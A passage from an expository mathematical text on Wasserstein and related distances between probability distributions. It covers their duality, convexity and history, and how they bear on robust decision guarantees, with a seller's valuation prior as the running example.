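For any a and b that satisfy the dual constraint, the dual objective is at most the expected distance under any coupling γ. Because γ has the marginals μ and ν, the dual objective equals the sum of γ(x, y)[b(y) − a(x)] over all pairs, and the constraint keeps each bracket at or below d(x, y). By the duality theorem of linear programming, the maximum of the dual objective equals the minimum expected distance over all couplings.

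It remains to replace a and b by a single function. Given a solution of the dual, let

f(z) = min over x of [a(x) + d(x, z)].

The function f has Lipschitz constant 1 because the ground metric satisfies the triangle inequality. We have f(y) ≥ b(y) at each destination, because the constraint keeps b(y) at or below every term in the minimum, and f(x) ≤ a(x) at each origin, because d(x, x) = 0. Replacing both a and b with f therefore satisfies the constraints and cannot lower the objective, which becomes E_ν[f] − E_μ[f].

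The variables can be read as prices. Suppose μ describes where a farmer's grain is, ν describes where the farmer needs it, and d(x, y) is the cost of carting one unit from x to y. A merchant offers to buy the farmer's grain for a(x) per unit at x and to sell the farmer grain for b(y) per unit at y. If b(y) − a(x) exceeded d(x, y) on some route, the farmer would do better to cart the grain along it, so the merchant looks for the most profitable prices that keep b(y) − a(x) at or below d(x, y) on every route. By duality, the merchant's highest profit equals the farmer's lowest carting cost.

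In the running example, suitable prices are 0 at location 0, 8 at location 8 and 6 at location 10, which differ by no more than the distances between the locations. The merchant buys half a unit at location 0 for nothing and half a unit at location 10 for 3, then sells a quarter of a unit at location 0 for nothing and three quarters at location 8 for 6. The profit is 3. This proves that the plan with cost 3 is optimal, without comparing it with any other plan.

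These prices also rise by exactly the carting cost on both routes in the best plan, by 8 from 0 to 8 and by 2 from 10 to 8. In general, as Vershik states, a plan is optimal if and only if some function with Lipschitz constant 1 changes by the full distance along almost all of the plan's moves.

A less suitable function still gives a lower bound on the distance. With f(x) = x, the averages are the means of the two priors, 5 and 6, which differ by 1. So the Wasserstein distance between priors on a line is never smaller than the gap between their means, though here it is three times as large.

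Duality also bounds the effect of a wrong prior on a decision's expected payoff. If a payoff changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, its expected values under two priors differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. If a broker receives 5% of the buyer's valuation, their expected income therefore falls by at most 15 cents when the prior changes from ν to μ. Unlike the corresponding bound for total variation, this one does not cover payoffs that jump, such as revenue from a posted price.

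### Convexity

The order-1 distance is a convex metric, meaning a metric that is a convex function of the pair of priors. For any priors μ₀, μ₁, ν₀ and ν₁ and any t between 0 and 1,

W((1 − t)μ₀ + tμ₁, (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁) ≤ (1 − t) W(μ₀, ν₀) + t W(μ₁, ν₁).

We prove the inequality by mixing optimal couplings. Let γ₀ be an optimal coupling of μ₀ and ν₀, and γ₁ an optimal coupling of μ₁ and ν₁. Suppose we toss a coin that lands heads with probability t, then draw the pair (x, y) from γ₁ after heads and from γ₀ after tails. Then x follows (1 − t)μ₀ + tμ₁ and y follows (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁, so this is a coupling of the two mixtures. Its average distance is the right-hand side of the inequality. An optimal coupling of the mixtures has an average distance no larger than this.

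The distance between the mixtures can be much smaller than the average distance between the pairs. Let μ₀ and ν₁ be the point mass at 0, and μ₁ and ν₀ the point mass at 10. Then μ₀ is at distance 10 from ν₀, and μ₁ is at distance 10 from ν₁. With t = 1/2, both mixtures put half their probability on 0 and half on 10, so the distance between them is 0. The mixed coupling moves half the probability from 0 to 10 and the other half from 10 to 0, although none of it needs to move.

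The dual formula also shows that the distance is convex, because E_ν[f] − E_μ[f] is linear in the two priors for each fixed f, and the largest of a family of linear functions is convex. It also shows that the mixture (1 − t)μ + tν is at distance exactly t W(μ, ν) from μ, because mixing multiplies every difference in averages by t. For example, if the share of buyers who place no value on the item falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the distance from the point mass at 10 falls from 1 to 0.1.

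### Total variation as a special case

The ground metric doesn't have to be the difference in dollars. If any two distinct states are at distance 1, the average distance under a coupling is the probability that x and y differ. The smallest such probability over all couplings is the total variation distance, as Gibbs and Su note in their survey. Total variation is therefore the order-1 Wasserstein distance for a ground metric that treats all errors in the state as equally large.

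Duality recovers the original definition of total variation distance. With this ground metric, a function has Lipschitz constant at most 1 when its values span a range of at most 1. The difference in averages is greatest for a function that is 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, and it equals the difference between the event's probabilities under μ and ν. In the example, that event is a valuation of 8, which has probability 3/4 under ν and 0 under μ, so the total variation distance is 3/4.

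The proof of convexity does not depend on the choice of ground metric, so total variation is also a convex metric, although it does not induce the weak topology.

The ratio of the Wasserstein distance to total variation can vary widely only if the distances between states do. If no two states are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most D times total variation, because the probability that the priors do not share has to move at most D. If distinct states are always at least δ apart, the Wasserstein distance is at least δ times total variation. For a seller who allows only for valuations of 0 and 10, δ = D = 10, so the Wasserstein distance is exactly ten times total variation and the two metrics differ only in scale.

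### Distances of order p

Many authors raise the ground distance to a power before averaging. For p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p(μ, ν) = ( inf { E_γ[d(x, y)^p] : γ a coupling of μ and ν } )^(1/p).

A higher order penalises long moves more heavily. Suppose half the probability is at 0 and half at 1, and the target has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves everything by 1. Another leaves the probability at 1 in place and moves the rest from 0 to 2. Both plans have an average distance of 1, which is the smallest possible, so both are optimal for order 1. Only the first is optimal for order 2, because its average squared distance is 1, while the second's is 2.

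On a line, the plan that preserves order is optimal for every p. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wasserstein metric*, an entry by the probabilist Ludger Rüschendorf, Salvemini proved the resulting formula for discrete distributions and Dall'Aglio proved it in general:

W_p(μ, ν)^p = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p du.

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of μ, the valuation below which a share u of the probability lies, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for ν. In the running example the quantiles agree for the lowest quarter of the probability, differ by 8 for the next quarter and differ by 2 for the upper half. The integral is 3 for p = 1 and 64/4 + 4/2 = 18 for p = 2, so the order-2 distance is √18, or about 4.24.

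All these distances are metrics. The gluing argument also works for them, using Minkowski's inequality (the triangle inequality for averages of p-th powers) in the last step. *A Duality-Based Proof of the Triangle Inequality* (2023) uses a duality argument instead of gluing.

For p above 1, however, they are not convex. Take a point mass and move a fraction t of it by a distance of 1. There is only one coupling, and its average p-th power is t, so the distance from the original point mass is

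W_p = t^(1/p).

Convexity would require the distance to be at most t when a fraction t of the probability moves, since the distance is 0 when nothing moves and 1 when everything does. With p = 2, moving one hundredth of the probability produces a distance of 0.1, which is ten times that bound. For any p > 1, the relative excess is largest for small changes, because the ratio of t^(1/p) to t grows without limit as t approaches zero.

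A higher order gives rare large errors more weight relative to common small ones. Around a point mass, a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 allows at most a tenth of the probability to move by 1 under order 1, but only a hundredth under order 2. For the seller, the one-in-ten zero is at distance 1 under order 1 and about 3.16 under order 2, while the one-cent shift stays at 0.01 under both.

The p-th power W_p^p, by contrast, is convex. It is the smallest average of d(x, y)^p over all couplings, and the coin-toss argument for mixing two couplings works with any function of x and y in place of d(x, y). But for p above 1, W_p^p is not a metric. With p = 2, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, and so is the squared distance from 1 to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which violates the triangle inequality. Taking the p-th root gives W_p, which satisfies the triangle inequality but is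 not convex.

A ball around a single prior is still convex under any order, because W_p ≤ r exactly when W_p^p ≤ r^p. Any order therefore works for an argument that needs only convex balls, but not every order works if the distance itself must grow at most in proportion to t. Vershik considers order 1 more physically significant and order 2 much more convenient technically and geometrically.

### From Monge to "Wasserstein"

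The French geometer Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781. He asked how to move earth from where it is dug out to where it is built up so that the total of mass times distance is as small as possible. Monge required each piece of earth to have a single destination. That version has no solution in the running example, where the lump of one half at 0 must split in two, which couplings allow.

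The problem arose again in Soviet freight planning. Schrijver's *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* describes a 1930 article in which A. N. Tolstoi solved a large case on the Soviet railway network. Tolstoi tested whether changing a cycle of routes would lower the cost, much as swapping destinations improved the independent coupling above.

Leonid Kantorovich developed the general theory. Vershik dates its first publication to a 1942 note, which contains the continuous problem on a compact metric space, its dual and the criterion for optimality. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics dates the order-1 metric to 1940. Kantorovich connected the problem with Monge's only in a later note. Another paper, written with M. K. Gavurin, was not published until 1949, a delay Vershik attributes to Soviet censorship of work touching on economics. In the late 1950s, Kantorovich and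 his student G. Sh. Rubinstein turned the distance into a norm on differences of measures and identified the Lipschitz functions as the dual space.

The distance is named after Vaserstein, whose *Markov Processes over Denumerable Products of Spaces, Describing Large Systems of Automata* (1969) includes the order-1 distance and gives a criterion for these Markov processes to have only one stationary distribution. Roland Dobrushin called it the Vasershtein distance when writing about random fields in 1970, and English-speaking authors settled on the spelling "Wasserstein".

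The distance could also be named after several other people. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Corrado Gini defined the order-1 distance for discrete distributions on the line in 1914, and C. L. Mallows introduced the order-2 distance in statistics in 1972, where it became known as the Mallows metric. The entry suggests that "Gini–Dall'Aglio–Kantorovich–Vasershtein–Mallows metric" might be historically correct, but that "minimal L_p-metric" is preferable for simplicity. Vershik prefers "Kantorovich metric", and complains that he spent years explaining that metrics from many fields were special cases of it.

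Vaserstein uses the spelling "Vaserstein", but "Wasserstein" is more common. On the web page *Papers with my name in title*, Vaserstein counted 768 titles containing "Wasserstein" and 16 containing "Vaserstein". *Publications of L.N. Vaserstein* lists seven other spellings in the Latin alphabet, including "Wasserstein".

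## Which other metrics are both weak and convex?

Ball and Kattwinkel call a metric on priors weak if it induces the weak topology. They prove that if a metric is both weak and convex, its neighbourhoods give every decision with bounded payoffs a robust guarantee. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is always convex, but it is weak only if the distances between states are bounded. Several other metrics have both properties, and most of them compare two priors by the averages that a limited class of functions takes under each.

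### Bounded and unbounded ground metrics

Suppose an insurer faces a claim of n dollars with probability 1/n and no claim otherwise. The insurer's prior, like the seller's prior with probability 1/n on a valuation of 10 + n, converges in the weak topology to a point mass as n grows. The insurer's point mass is at 0, but the prior's Wasserstein distance from it stays at 1.

Capping the ground metric removes the discrepancy. Let the distance between two claims be their difference in dollars or 1, whichever is smaller. Moving probability 1/n from 0 to n then gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 × 1/n, which tends to zero. The capped distance is still a metric, because a detour through a third claim is never shorter than the direct route. The detour's length is at least 1 if either leg reaches the cap, and is unchanged otherwise. Distances below 1 also stay the same, so the same sequences of states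 converge.

The same holds for any bounded ground metric that induces the topology on the states. *Completeness of the space of separable measures in the Kantorovich-Rubinshteĭn metric* (2024) proves that, on a bounded space, a sequence converges in the Wasserstein distance exactly when it converges in the weak topology.

To see why Wasserstein convergence implies weak convergence, suppose the distance from μₙ to μ tends to zero. By duality, the average of every Lipschitz function converges. A bounded continuous function h need not be Lipschitz, but the functions

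h_k(x) = inf over y of [h(y) + k d(x, y)]

are Lipschitz, never exceed h, and increase to h as k grows. The average of h under μₙ is at least the average of h_k, which tends to the average of h_k under μ. For large k that is close to the average of h under μ. So the averages of h cannot settle below their proper limit, and the same argument for −h shows that they cannot settle above it.

For the other direction, the averages of all functions with Lipschitz constant 1 must converge at the same rate. Afonin and Bogachev (2022), in *Kantorovich type topologies on spaces of measures and convergence of barycenters*, prove this with a compactness argument. For any small ε, a single compact set of states has probability at least 1 − ε under every prior in the sequence. On that set, finitely many of the functions approximate all the others to within ε, and weak convergence ensures that the averages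 of those finitely many functions converge at a common rate. Outside the set, a function contributes at most ε times its largest absolute value to its average. This bound fails when the functions are unbounded, as in the insurer's case.

With an unbounded ground metric, convergence in the Wasserstein distance requires more than weak convergence. Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, quotes the general result for order p, which is that the average p-th power of the distance from a fixed state must also converge to its value under the limit. The insurer example fails this condition because the average claim is 1 for every n but 0 in the limit. Afonin and Bogachev give an equivalent requirement, that the part of the average distance that comes from states more than R away from the fixed state must become small as R grows, uniformly over the sequence. For the insurer,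 that part is 1 whenever n exceeds R.

An unbounded ground metric also makes some Wasserstein distances infinite, so the Wasserstein distance is not strictly a metric on the set of all priors. This happens because, as *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (2021) points out, every prior has a finite average distance from a fixed state only if the state space is bounded. Ball and Kattwinkel verify that Wasserstein neighbourhoods still give robust guarantees for bounded payoffs, so a decision-maker who only wants robustness does not need to cap the ground metric.

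Whether a cap does harm depends on the payoffs. An insurer who pays claims in full has an expected cost of 1 dollar for every n, yet under the capped distance these priors approach certainty of no claim as n grows. The uncapped distance limits this error because the expected cost can't change by more than that distance. If the policy pays at most a million dollars, the expected cost tends to zero as n grows, so the cap does less harm.

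The cap's level doesn't affect which priors converge, but it does affect how errors compare. With a cap of 1 dollar, the seller's one-cent shift is still at distance 0.01 from the point mass at 10, while the distance for the one-in-ten chance of zero falls from 1 to 0.1. With any cap below 10 cents, the one-in-ten chance of zero becomes the smaller change, as it is in total variation.

### The Kantorovich–Rubinstein and Fortet–Mourier norms

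Instead of capping the distances between states, one can limit the functions in the dual formula. *Probability-graphons* (2023) follows a 2018 book by Vladimir Bogachev in defining two norms this way. For a pair of priors they are

KR(μ, ν) = sup { E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] : sup |f| ≤ 1 and Lip(f) ≤ 1 },

FM(μ, ν) = sup { E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] : sup |f| + Lip(f) ≤ 1 }.

Here sup |f| is the largest absolute value of f, and Lip(f) is its smallest Lipschitz constant. KR stands for Kantorovich–Rubinstein and FM for Fortet–Mourier. Both norms induce the weak topology on priors.

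For point masses at two states x and y a distance d apart, the difference in averages is f(x) − f(y). Under the Kantorovich–Rubinstein conditions, it can't exceed d, because of the Lipschitz constant, or 2, because f lies between −1 and 1. A function that rises from −1 at y with slope 1 until it reaches 1 attains the smaller of these limits, so

KR = min(d, 2).

Under the Fortet–Mourier condition, f has to divide a total of 1 between its size b and its Lipschitz constant L. The difference is then at most Ld and at most 2b. The best division makes these limits equal, which gives L = 2/(2 + d) and b = d/(2 + d), so

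FM = 2d/(2 + d).

For the one-cent shift, both norms give about 0.01. For point masses at 0 and 10, they give 2 and 1.67. The distribution with probability 0.1 at 0 and 0.9 at 10 differs from the point mass at 10 in the location of only a tenth of the probability, so the distances between them are a tenth as large, 0.2 and 0.17.

The two norms never differ by more than a factor of 2:

FM ≤ KR ≤ 2 FM.

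A function whose size and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1 also meets the Kantorovich–Rubinstein conditions, which proves the first inequality. If f meets the Kantorovich–Rubinstein conditions, then f/2 meets the Fortet–Mourier condition and gives half the difference in averages, which proves the second inequality. The factor of 2 is the smallest possible, since two point masses at distance 2 have KR = 2 and FM = 1. A Kantorovich–Rubinstein neighbourhood of radius r therefore lies inside the Fortet–Mourier neighbourhood of radius r, and that lies inside the Kantorovich–Rubinstein neighbourhood of radius 2r.

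On priors, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm is a Wasserstein distance with the ground metric min(d, 2). If f lies between −1 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1, then f(x) and f(y) differ by at most min(d(x, y), 2), so f has Lipschitz constant 1 for the capped metric. Conversely, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 for the capped metric varies by at most 2, so subtracting a suitable constant puts it between −1 and 1. This leaves E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] unchanged because both priors have total probability 1. The two classes of functions therefore produce the same differences in averages, and by duality the supremum of these differences is the Wasserstein distance for the capped metric. One can thus compute the norm by solving the usual transport problem with capped distances.

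The Fortet–Mourier norm is not a Wasserstein distance for any ground metric. To match the norm on point masses, the ground metric would have to be 2d/(2 + d) between points a distance d apart. Suppose half the probability moves from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1,000 to 1,010. The Wasserstein distance for that ground metric is the average of 2/3 and 5/3, about 1.17. The Fortet–Mourier norm is only about 0.92, because it uses the same function for both moves, and the short move requires a steep function while the long one requires a function with large values.

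### Conflicting names

Authors do not agree on what to call these norms. *Two Instances of Chaos in Deterministic and Quantum Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses "Fortet–Mourier" for the version that Bogachev's book calls Kantorovich–Rubinstein, and Afonin and Bogachev treat the two names as synonyms. *A Hopf-like formula for mean-field spin glass models* (2024) defines the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm without bounding the functions' values, so the norm equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance. *Distributional stability of sparse inverse covariance matrix estimators* (2024) uses "Fortet–Mourier" for a different family of distances, one for each order p.

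The original Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm applies only to measures with total mass zero, such as the difference between two priors, but it can be extended to other measures in several ways. *Families of extensions of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein and Lipschitz norms* (2021) proposes a family of extensions and notes that one of them, applied to priors, is also called Fortet–Mourier.

The bounded-Lipschitz metric, also called the Dudley metric after the mathematician Richard Dudley, is usually the Fortet–Mourier norm defined above, the version with the sum. But *Probability-graphons* uses "bounded Lipschitz distance" for the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) lists Dudley's metric among those known to induce the weak topology.

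Checking the condition on the functions is therefore safer than relying on the name. For example, *Limit theorems for translation flows* (2012) equates a Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm that uses only functions between −1 and 1 with the uncapped Wasserstein distance on every bounded space. The two are equal only if no two states are more than 2 apart. For the point masses at 0 and 10, the norm is 2 and the Wasserstein distance is 10.

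### Why every norm gives a convex metric

Ball and Kattwinkel observe that any metric induced by a norm is convex. For such a metric, the distance between μ and ν is ‖μ − ν‖. The difference between two mixtures is the mixture of the differences, so the triangle inequality for the norm gives

‖(1 − t)(μ₀ − ν₀) + t(μ₁ − ν₁)‖ ≤ (1 − t)‖μ₀ − ν₀‖ + t‖μ₁ − ν₁‖,

which is the definition of convexity. If a prior moves a fraction t of the way towards another in a straight line, a norm also makes the distance exactly t times the whole.

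A metric can induce the weak topology without being convex. Take the order-1 Wasserstein distance W with a bounded ground metric. Its square root √W is also a metric, because √(a + b) ≤ √a + √b, and the same sequences converge under it. But √W isn't convex, for the same reason that the order-2 distance isn't. Moving a fraction t of the probability over a ground distance of 1 gives √t, which is more than t.

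The metric min(W, 1) caps the distance between priors instead of the distance between states. It is still not weak, because the insurer's priors stay at distance 1 from the point mass at 0. It is also no longer convex. If a prior puts all its probability on 10, moving a tenth of that probability to 0 produces a distance of 1, the same as moving all of it.

### Integral probability metrics

The dual formulas above all follow one pattern. Choose a class F of functions of the state, and define

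D_F(μ, ν) = sup { |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]| : f in F }.

Such distances are called integral probability metrics. Peyré (2025) also calls them "dual norms" in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. Functions with Lipschitz constant 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and all functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation. *Wasserstein distance estimates for jump-diffusion processes* (2022) notes that the Kolmogorov distance is also an integral probability metric, given by indicator functions, which are 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere. Here the events have the form "the valuation is at most t".

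Every distance of this kind is convex, by the same argument as for the dual formula of the Wasserstein distance. Symmetry and the triangle inequality hold for each f and carry over to the supremum. The distance is therefore a metric as long as it is always finite and F distinguishes any two different priors.

Whether the metric is weak depends on the size of the class F. If F contains functions that jump, the distance may stay large while the states converge, as the one-cent shift shows for total variation and the Kolmogorov distance. If F is too small, the distance between two different distributions may be zero. For example, if F contains only f(x) = x, the distance is the gap between the means, so it is zero between a valuation that is certain to be 5 and one that is equally likely to be 0 or 10.

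A smaller class never gives a larger distance. *On the distance between probability density functions* (2013) uses this to show that the Fortet–Mourier distance is at most the Wasserstein distance and at most the total variation distance (defined without the factor of one half). So a sequence that converges in either of the larger distances also converges in the Fortet–Mourier distance.

The class of test functions can be much smaller and still give the weak topology. For states on the real line, the smooth Wasserstein distance of order r uses only functions whose values and first r derivatives all lie between −1 and 1. For r = 1 this is essentially the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm. Higher orders allow fewer functions, but *Wasserstein distance estimates for jump-diffusion processes* bounds the distance of order r − 1 by 3√(2D), where D is the distance of order r. So among the distances of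 order 1 and above, if one tends to zero, they all do.

Even a countable list of functions is enough. If f₀, f₁, f₂, … are continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 whose averages determine weak convergence, then summing the absolute differences in their averages with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on gives a norm that induces the weak topology. *Probability-graphons* uses a norm based on such a list. But this kind of norm is of little use to a decision-maker who has to choose a radius, because the distances depend on an arbitrary choice and ordering of functions.

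### Kernel distances

A kernel k(x, y) scores how similar two states are. For valuations in dollars, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) equals 1 when the valuations are the same and is close to 0 when they are several dollars apart. The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity within each prior with the average similarity between them:

MMD(μ, ν)² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

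where x and x′ are independent draws from μ, and y and y′ are independent draws from ν. A kernel must be positive definite, which ensures that the right-hand side is never negative.

This distance is an integral probability metric whose class F is the unit ball of a space of functions built from the kernel. It is convex because it is the length of the difference between two vectors in that space. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it can be computed without searching for the best coupling or function. For point masses at distance d, the Gaussian kernel gives √(2 − 2 exp(−d²/2)), which is about 0.01 for the one-cent shift. The distribution with probability 0.1 at 0 and 0.9 at 10 is at distance 0.14 from the point mass at 10.

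If the kernel is bounded and continuous, weak convergence makes all three averages in the formula converge, so the kernel distance tends to zero. The converse depends on the kernel and the state space. Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues (2020), in *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies*, prove when it holds:

- On a compact state space, such as valuations between 0 and 100, a bounded kernel induces the weak topology exactly when it is continuous and any two different priors have a positive distance.
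- On a locally compact space that is not compact, such as all nonnegative valuations, take a bounded kernel for which k(x, y) tends to zero as y moves off to infinity, for each fixed x. It induces the weak topology exactly when it is continuous and separates all finite signed measures.

A signed measure can put negative as well as positive amounts on states, and the amounts need not add up to 1. The second condition is therefore stricter than the first. In particular, it requires every prior to be at a positive distance from the zero measure. Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels on the real line meet the second condition.

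In 2018 Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf had stated that separating priors was enough on any locally compact space. The later theorem corrects this, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Guilbart had already constructed a counterexample in a 1978 thesis. Their own construction shows what goes wrong. Applied to the seller, it multiplies the Gaussian kernel by a function g that vanishes at 10 and at infinity:

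k(x, y) = g(x) exp(−(x − y)²/2) g(y), with g(x) = |x − 10| / (1 + (x − 10)²).

This kernel still separates any two priors. But because g(10) = 0, the distance between the point masses at 10 and at v is g(v). This distance is about 0.01 for a valuation of 9.99 and about 0.001 for a valuation of 1,010, and it tends to zero as v grows. A seller who used this metric would treat 1,010 dollars as ten times closer to 10 dollars than 9.99 dollars is. If valuations could not exceed 100 dollars, the same kernel would induce the weak topology, because no sequence of valuations could tend to infinity.

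An unbounded kernel cannot induce the weak topology on the set of all priors, because its distance is undefined for some of them.

### The properties compared

The last two columns of the following table give the distances from the point mass at 10 to the one-cent shift and to the one-in-ten zero, with valuations in dollars. Under all the weak metrics, the one-cent shift is about 0.01 away, but the distance to the one-in-ten zero ranges from 0.1 to 0.32. The next section defines the Prokhorov metric and explains why it is not convex.

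| Metric | Weak? | Convex? | One-cent shift | One-in-ten zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1, ground metric capped at 1 | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein, order 1, uncapped | no | yes | 0.01 | 1 |
| Wasserstein, order 2, ground metric capped at 1 | yes | no | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Kantorovich–Rubinstein | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Fortet–Mourier (Dudley's bounded-Lipschitz metric) | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.17 |
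| Smooth Wasserstein, order 1 or higher | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Kernel distance, Gaussian kernel | yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Prokhorov | yes | no | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total variation | no | yes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Kolmogorov | no | yes | 1 | 0.1 |

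## What do weak-topology compatibility and convexity each contribute?

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that neighbourhoods in a weak, convex metric give robust guarantees, using the two properties in different steps. Because the metric is weak, a tiny shift in the states can push a prior only slightly outside the neighbourhood. A small change in the probabilities then brings the prior back inside, because the metric is convex. The proof relies on a property of ambiguity sets called richness.

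### Rich and globally robust sets

An ambiguity set is globally robust if, in every decision problem with bounded payoffs, every decision has a robust guarantee over the set. A decision-maker who uses such a set can therefore look for the maxmin decision without checking afterwards whether its guarantee is robust.

An ambiguity set Π is rich if any sequence of priors that approaches it in the weak topology also approaches it in total variation. More precisely, whenever priors μ₁, μ₂, … converge in the weak topology to a prior in Π or on its boundary, there are priors ν₁, ν₂, … in Π such that TV(μₙ, νₙ) tends to zero.

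For example, the set of all priors with mean 5 and the set of all priors with median 10 both contain the prior that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10. If the upper half moves to 9.99, the new prior is outside both sets. Moving about 0.5% of the probability from 9.99 to 11 restores the mean, but restoring the median requires moving the whole upper half, because at least half of the probability must be at or above 10. As the upper half approaches 10 from below, the probability that must be moved shrinks towards zero for the mean but remains one half for the median, so only the mean set is rich.

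Every rich set is globally robust. To see why, let the payoffs lie between 0 and M, so that expected payoffs under two priors differ by at most M times their total variation distance. Then, for any decision x,

E_μₙ[u(x, θ)] ≥ E_νₙ[u(x, θ)] − M·TV(μₙ, νₙ) ≥ inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] : μ in Π } − M·TV(μₙ, νₙ).

The second inequality holds because νₙ is in Π. The last term tends to zero, so the expected payoff cannot stay below the guarantee by a fixed amount. The term is also the same for every decision, so a single bound on the shortfall covers them all. Ball and Kattwinkel call this stronger property uniform robustness.

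A robust guarantee can still be worthless. For example, a seller who knows only the mean valuation cannot guarantee any revenue.

### Why neighbourhoods in a weak, convex metric are rich

Let Π be the neighbourhood N_D(C, r), where D is a weak, convex metric and r is positive. Let μ₁, μ₂, … converge in the weak topology to a prior μ in Π or on its boundary. We need priors in Π that are close to μₙ in total variation.

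Some sequence of priors μ′ₙ in Π also converges to μ. Since D is weak, both sequences converge to μ in D, so D(μₙ, μ′ₙ) tends to zero. This is the only step that uses the weak property.

Each μ′ₙ is in the neighbourhood, so some prior ζₙ in C is within r + 1/n of it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from ζₙ to μₙ is at most r + eₙ, where eₙ = 1/n + D(μₙ, μ′ₙ) tends to zero.

Now mix μₙ with a little of ζₙ:

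νₙ = (1 − αₙ)μₙ + αₙζₙ, where αₙ = eₙ/(r + eₙ).

Since ζₙ is at distance zero from itself, convexity gives

D(νₙ, ζₙ) ≤ (1 − αₙ) D(μₙ, ζₙ) ≤ (1 − αₙ)(r + eₙ) = r.

So νₙ is in Π and differs from μₙ in at most a share αₙ of the probability. Since αₙ tends to zero, this proves that Π is rich.

For example, consider the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10. The point mass at 9.89 is at distance 0.11, so it lies just outside the ball. Here e is 0.01 and α is 0.01/0.11, or 1/11. If one buyer in eleven values the item at 10 and the others value it at 9.89, the average distance from 10 is exactly 0.1, so this prior is in the ball. Under this prior, a price of 9.90 sells to one buyer in eleven. If the lower valuation is closer to 9.90 but still below it, a prior in the ball can make the share who buy as small as we like. This price's guarantee over the ball is therefore already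 0 and cannot fall further.

The proof requires a positive radius. If r were 0, αₙ would be 1, and the mixture would replace μₙ entirely.

The proof also uses only half of the weak property, namely that priors which converge in the weak topology converge in D. A convex metric that meets this condition has neighbourhoods rich enough to prevent a guarantee from collapsing, but it can still put very different priors close together. One example is the kernel distance from the previous section that puts a valuation of 1,010 closer to 10 than 9.99 is.

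The uncapped Wasserstein distance fails even this half of the weak property. A prior that puts probability 1/n on a valuation of 10 + n and the rest on 10 is at distance 1 from the point mass at 10, however large n is. But richness allows small changes in probability, and moving the 1/n from 10 + n to 10 brings each prior into the ball. Ball and Kattwinkel use a general version of this change to show that neighbourhoods in the uncapped distance are also rich.

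### How fast a guarantee changes with the radius

Mixing with the centre also limits how much a guarantee can fall when the radius grows. Fix a decision with payoffs between 0 and M, and let V(r) be its guarantee over the neighbourhood of C with radius r. For a larger radius s, choose a prior within s of C under which the expected payoff is almost as low as V(s). Mix it with a nearby prior in C, giving weight r/s to the bad prior and 1 − r/s to the one in C. By convexity, this mixture is within r of C. Its expected payoff is therefore at least V(r). Apart from errors that we can make as small as we like,

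V(r) ≤ (r/s) V(s) + (1 − r/s) M,

because the payoff under the prior in C is at most M. Rearranging gives

V(r) − V(s) ≤ (1 − r/s)(M − V(s)) ≤ M(s − r)/s.

For instance, a price of 9 guarantees 8.10 dollars over the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around 10, and 8.01 dollars if the radius is 0.11, a loss of 0.09. Here M is 9, and the middle expression is 1/11 of 0.99, which equals the loss exactly. The cruder bound on the right is 0.82.

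Ball and Kattwinkel prove a bound of the cruder kind. Because it applies to all decisions at once, the highest guarantee any decision can achieve also varies continuously with the radius. They further show that if C is convex, each guarantee is a convex function of the radius, so the first small increase in the radius lowers the guarantee the most.

The bound is uninformative at a radius of 0, where it permits a loss of M. Such a loss can occur. For example, a price of 10 guarantees 10 dollars if the seller considers only the point mass at 10, but it guarantees nothing over a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius around it.

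This argument uses convexity but not the weak property, so it also holds for total variation. Over the total variation ball of radius r around the point mass at 10, a price of 10 guarantees 10(1 − r) dollars, which falls steadily as r grows. But the one-cent shift still reduces revenue to 0, and a seller who tested this price at slightly larger total variation radii would not detect this.

### Total variation: convex but not weak

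Under total variation, the proof of richness fails at its first step, because the point masses at 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on are all at distance 1 from the point mass at 10. With a radius of 0.1, e is always 0.9, so α is too. Convexity still ensures that mixing with the centre brings these priors into the ball, but the mixture has to replace nine tenths of the probability, however small the shift in valuations.

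The problem also arises when the seller is not certain of one valuation and the reference prior is a smooth bell-shaped curve. Rounding the valuation to two decimal places, then three, then four, and so on, gives priors that converge to the curve in the weak topology. Every rounded prior puts all its probability on numbers with finitely many decimals, to which the curve gives probability zero. A decision whose payoff is 0 at these numbers and 1 everywhere else guarantees an expected payoff of 1 − r over the total variation ball of radius r around the curve, but its expected payoff is 0 under every rounded prior.

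Ball and Kattwinkel extend this construction to any reference prior, provided that every state has other states arbitrarily close to it. Under this condition, total variation balls with a radius below 1 and sets containing only one prior are never globally robust.

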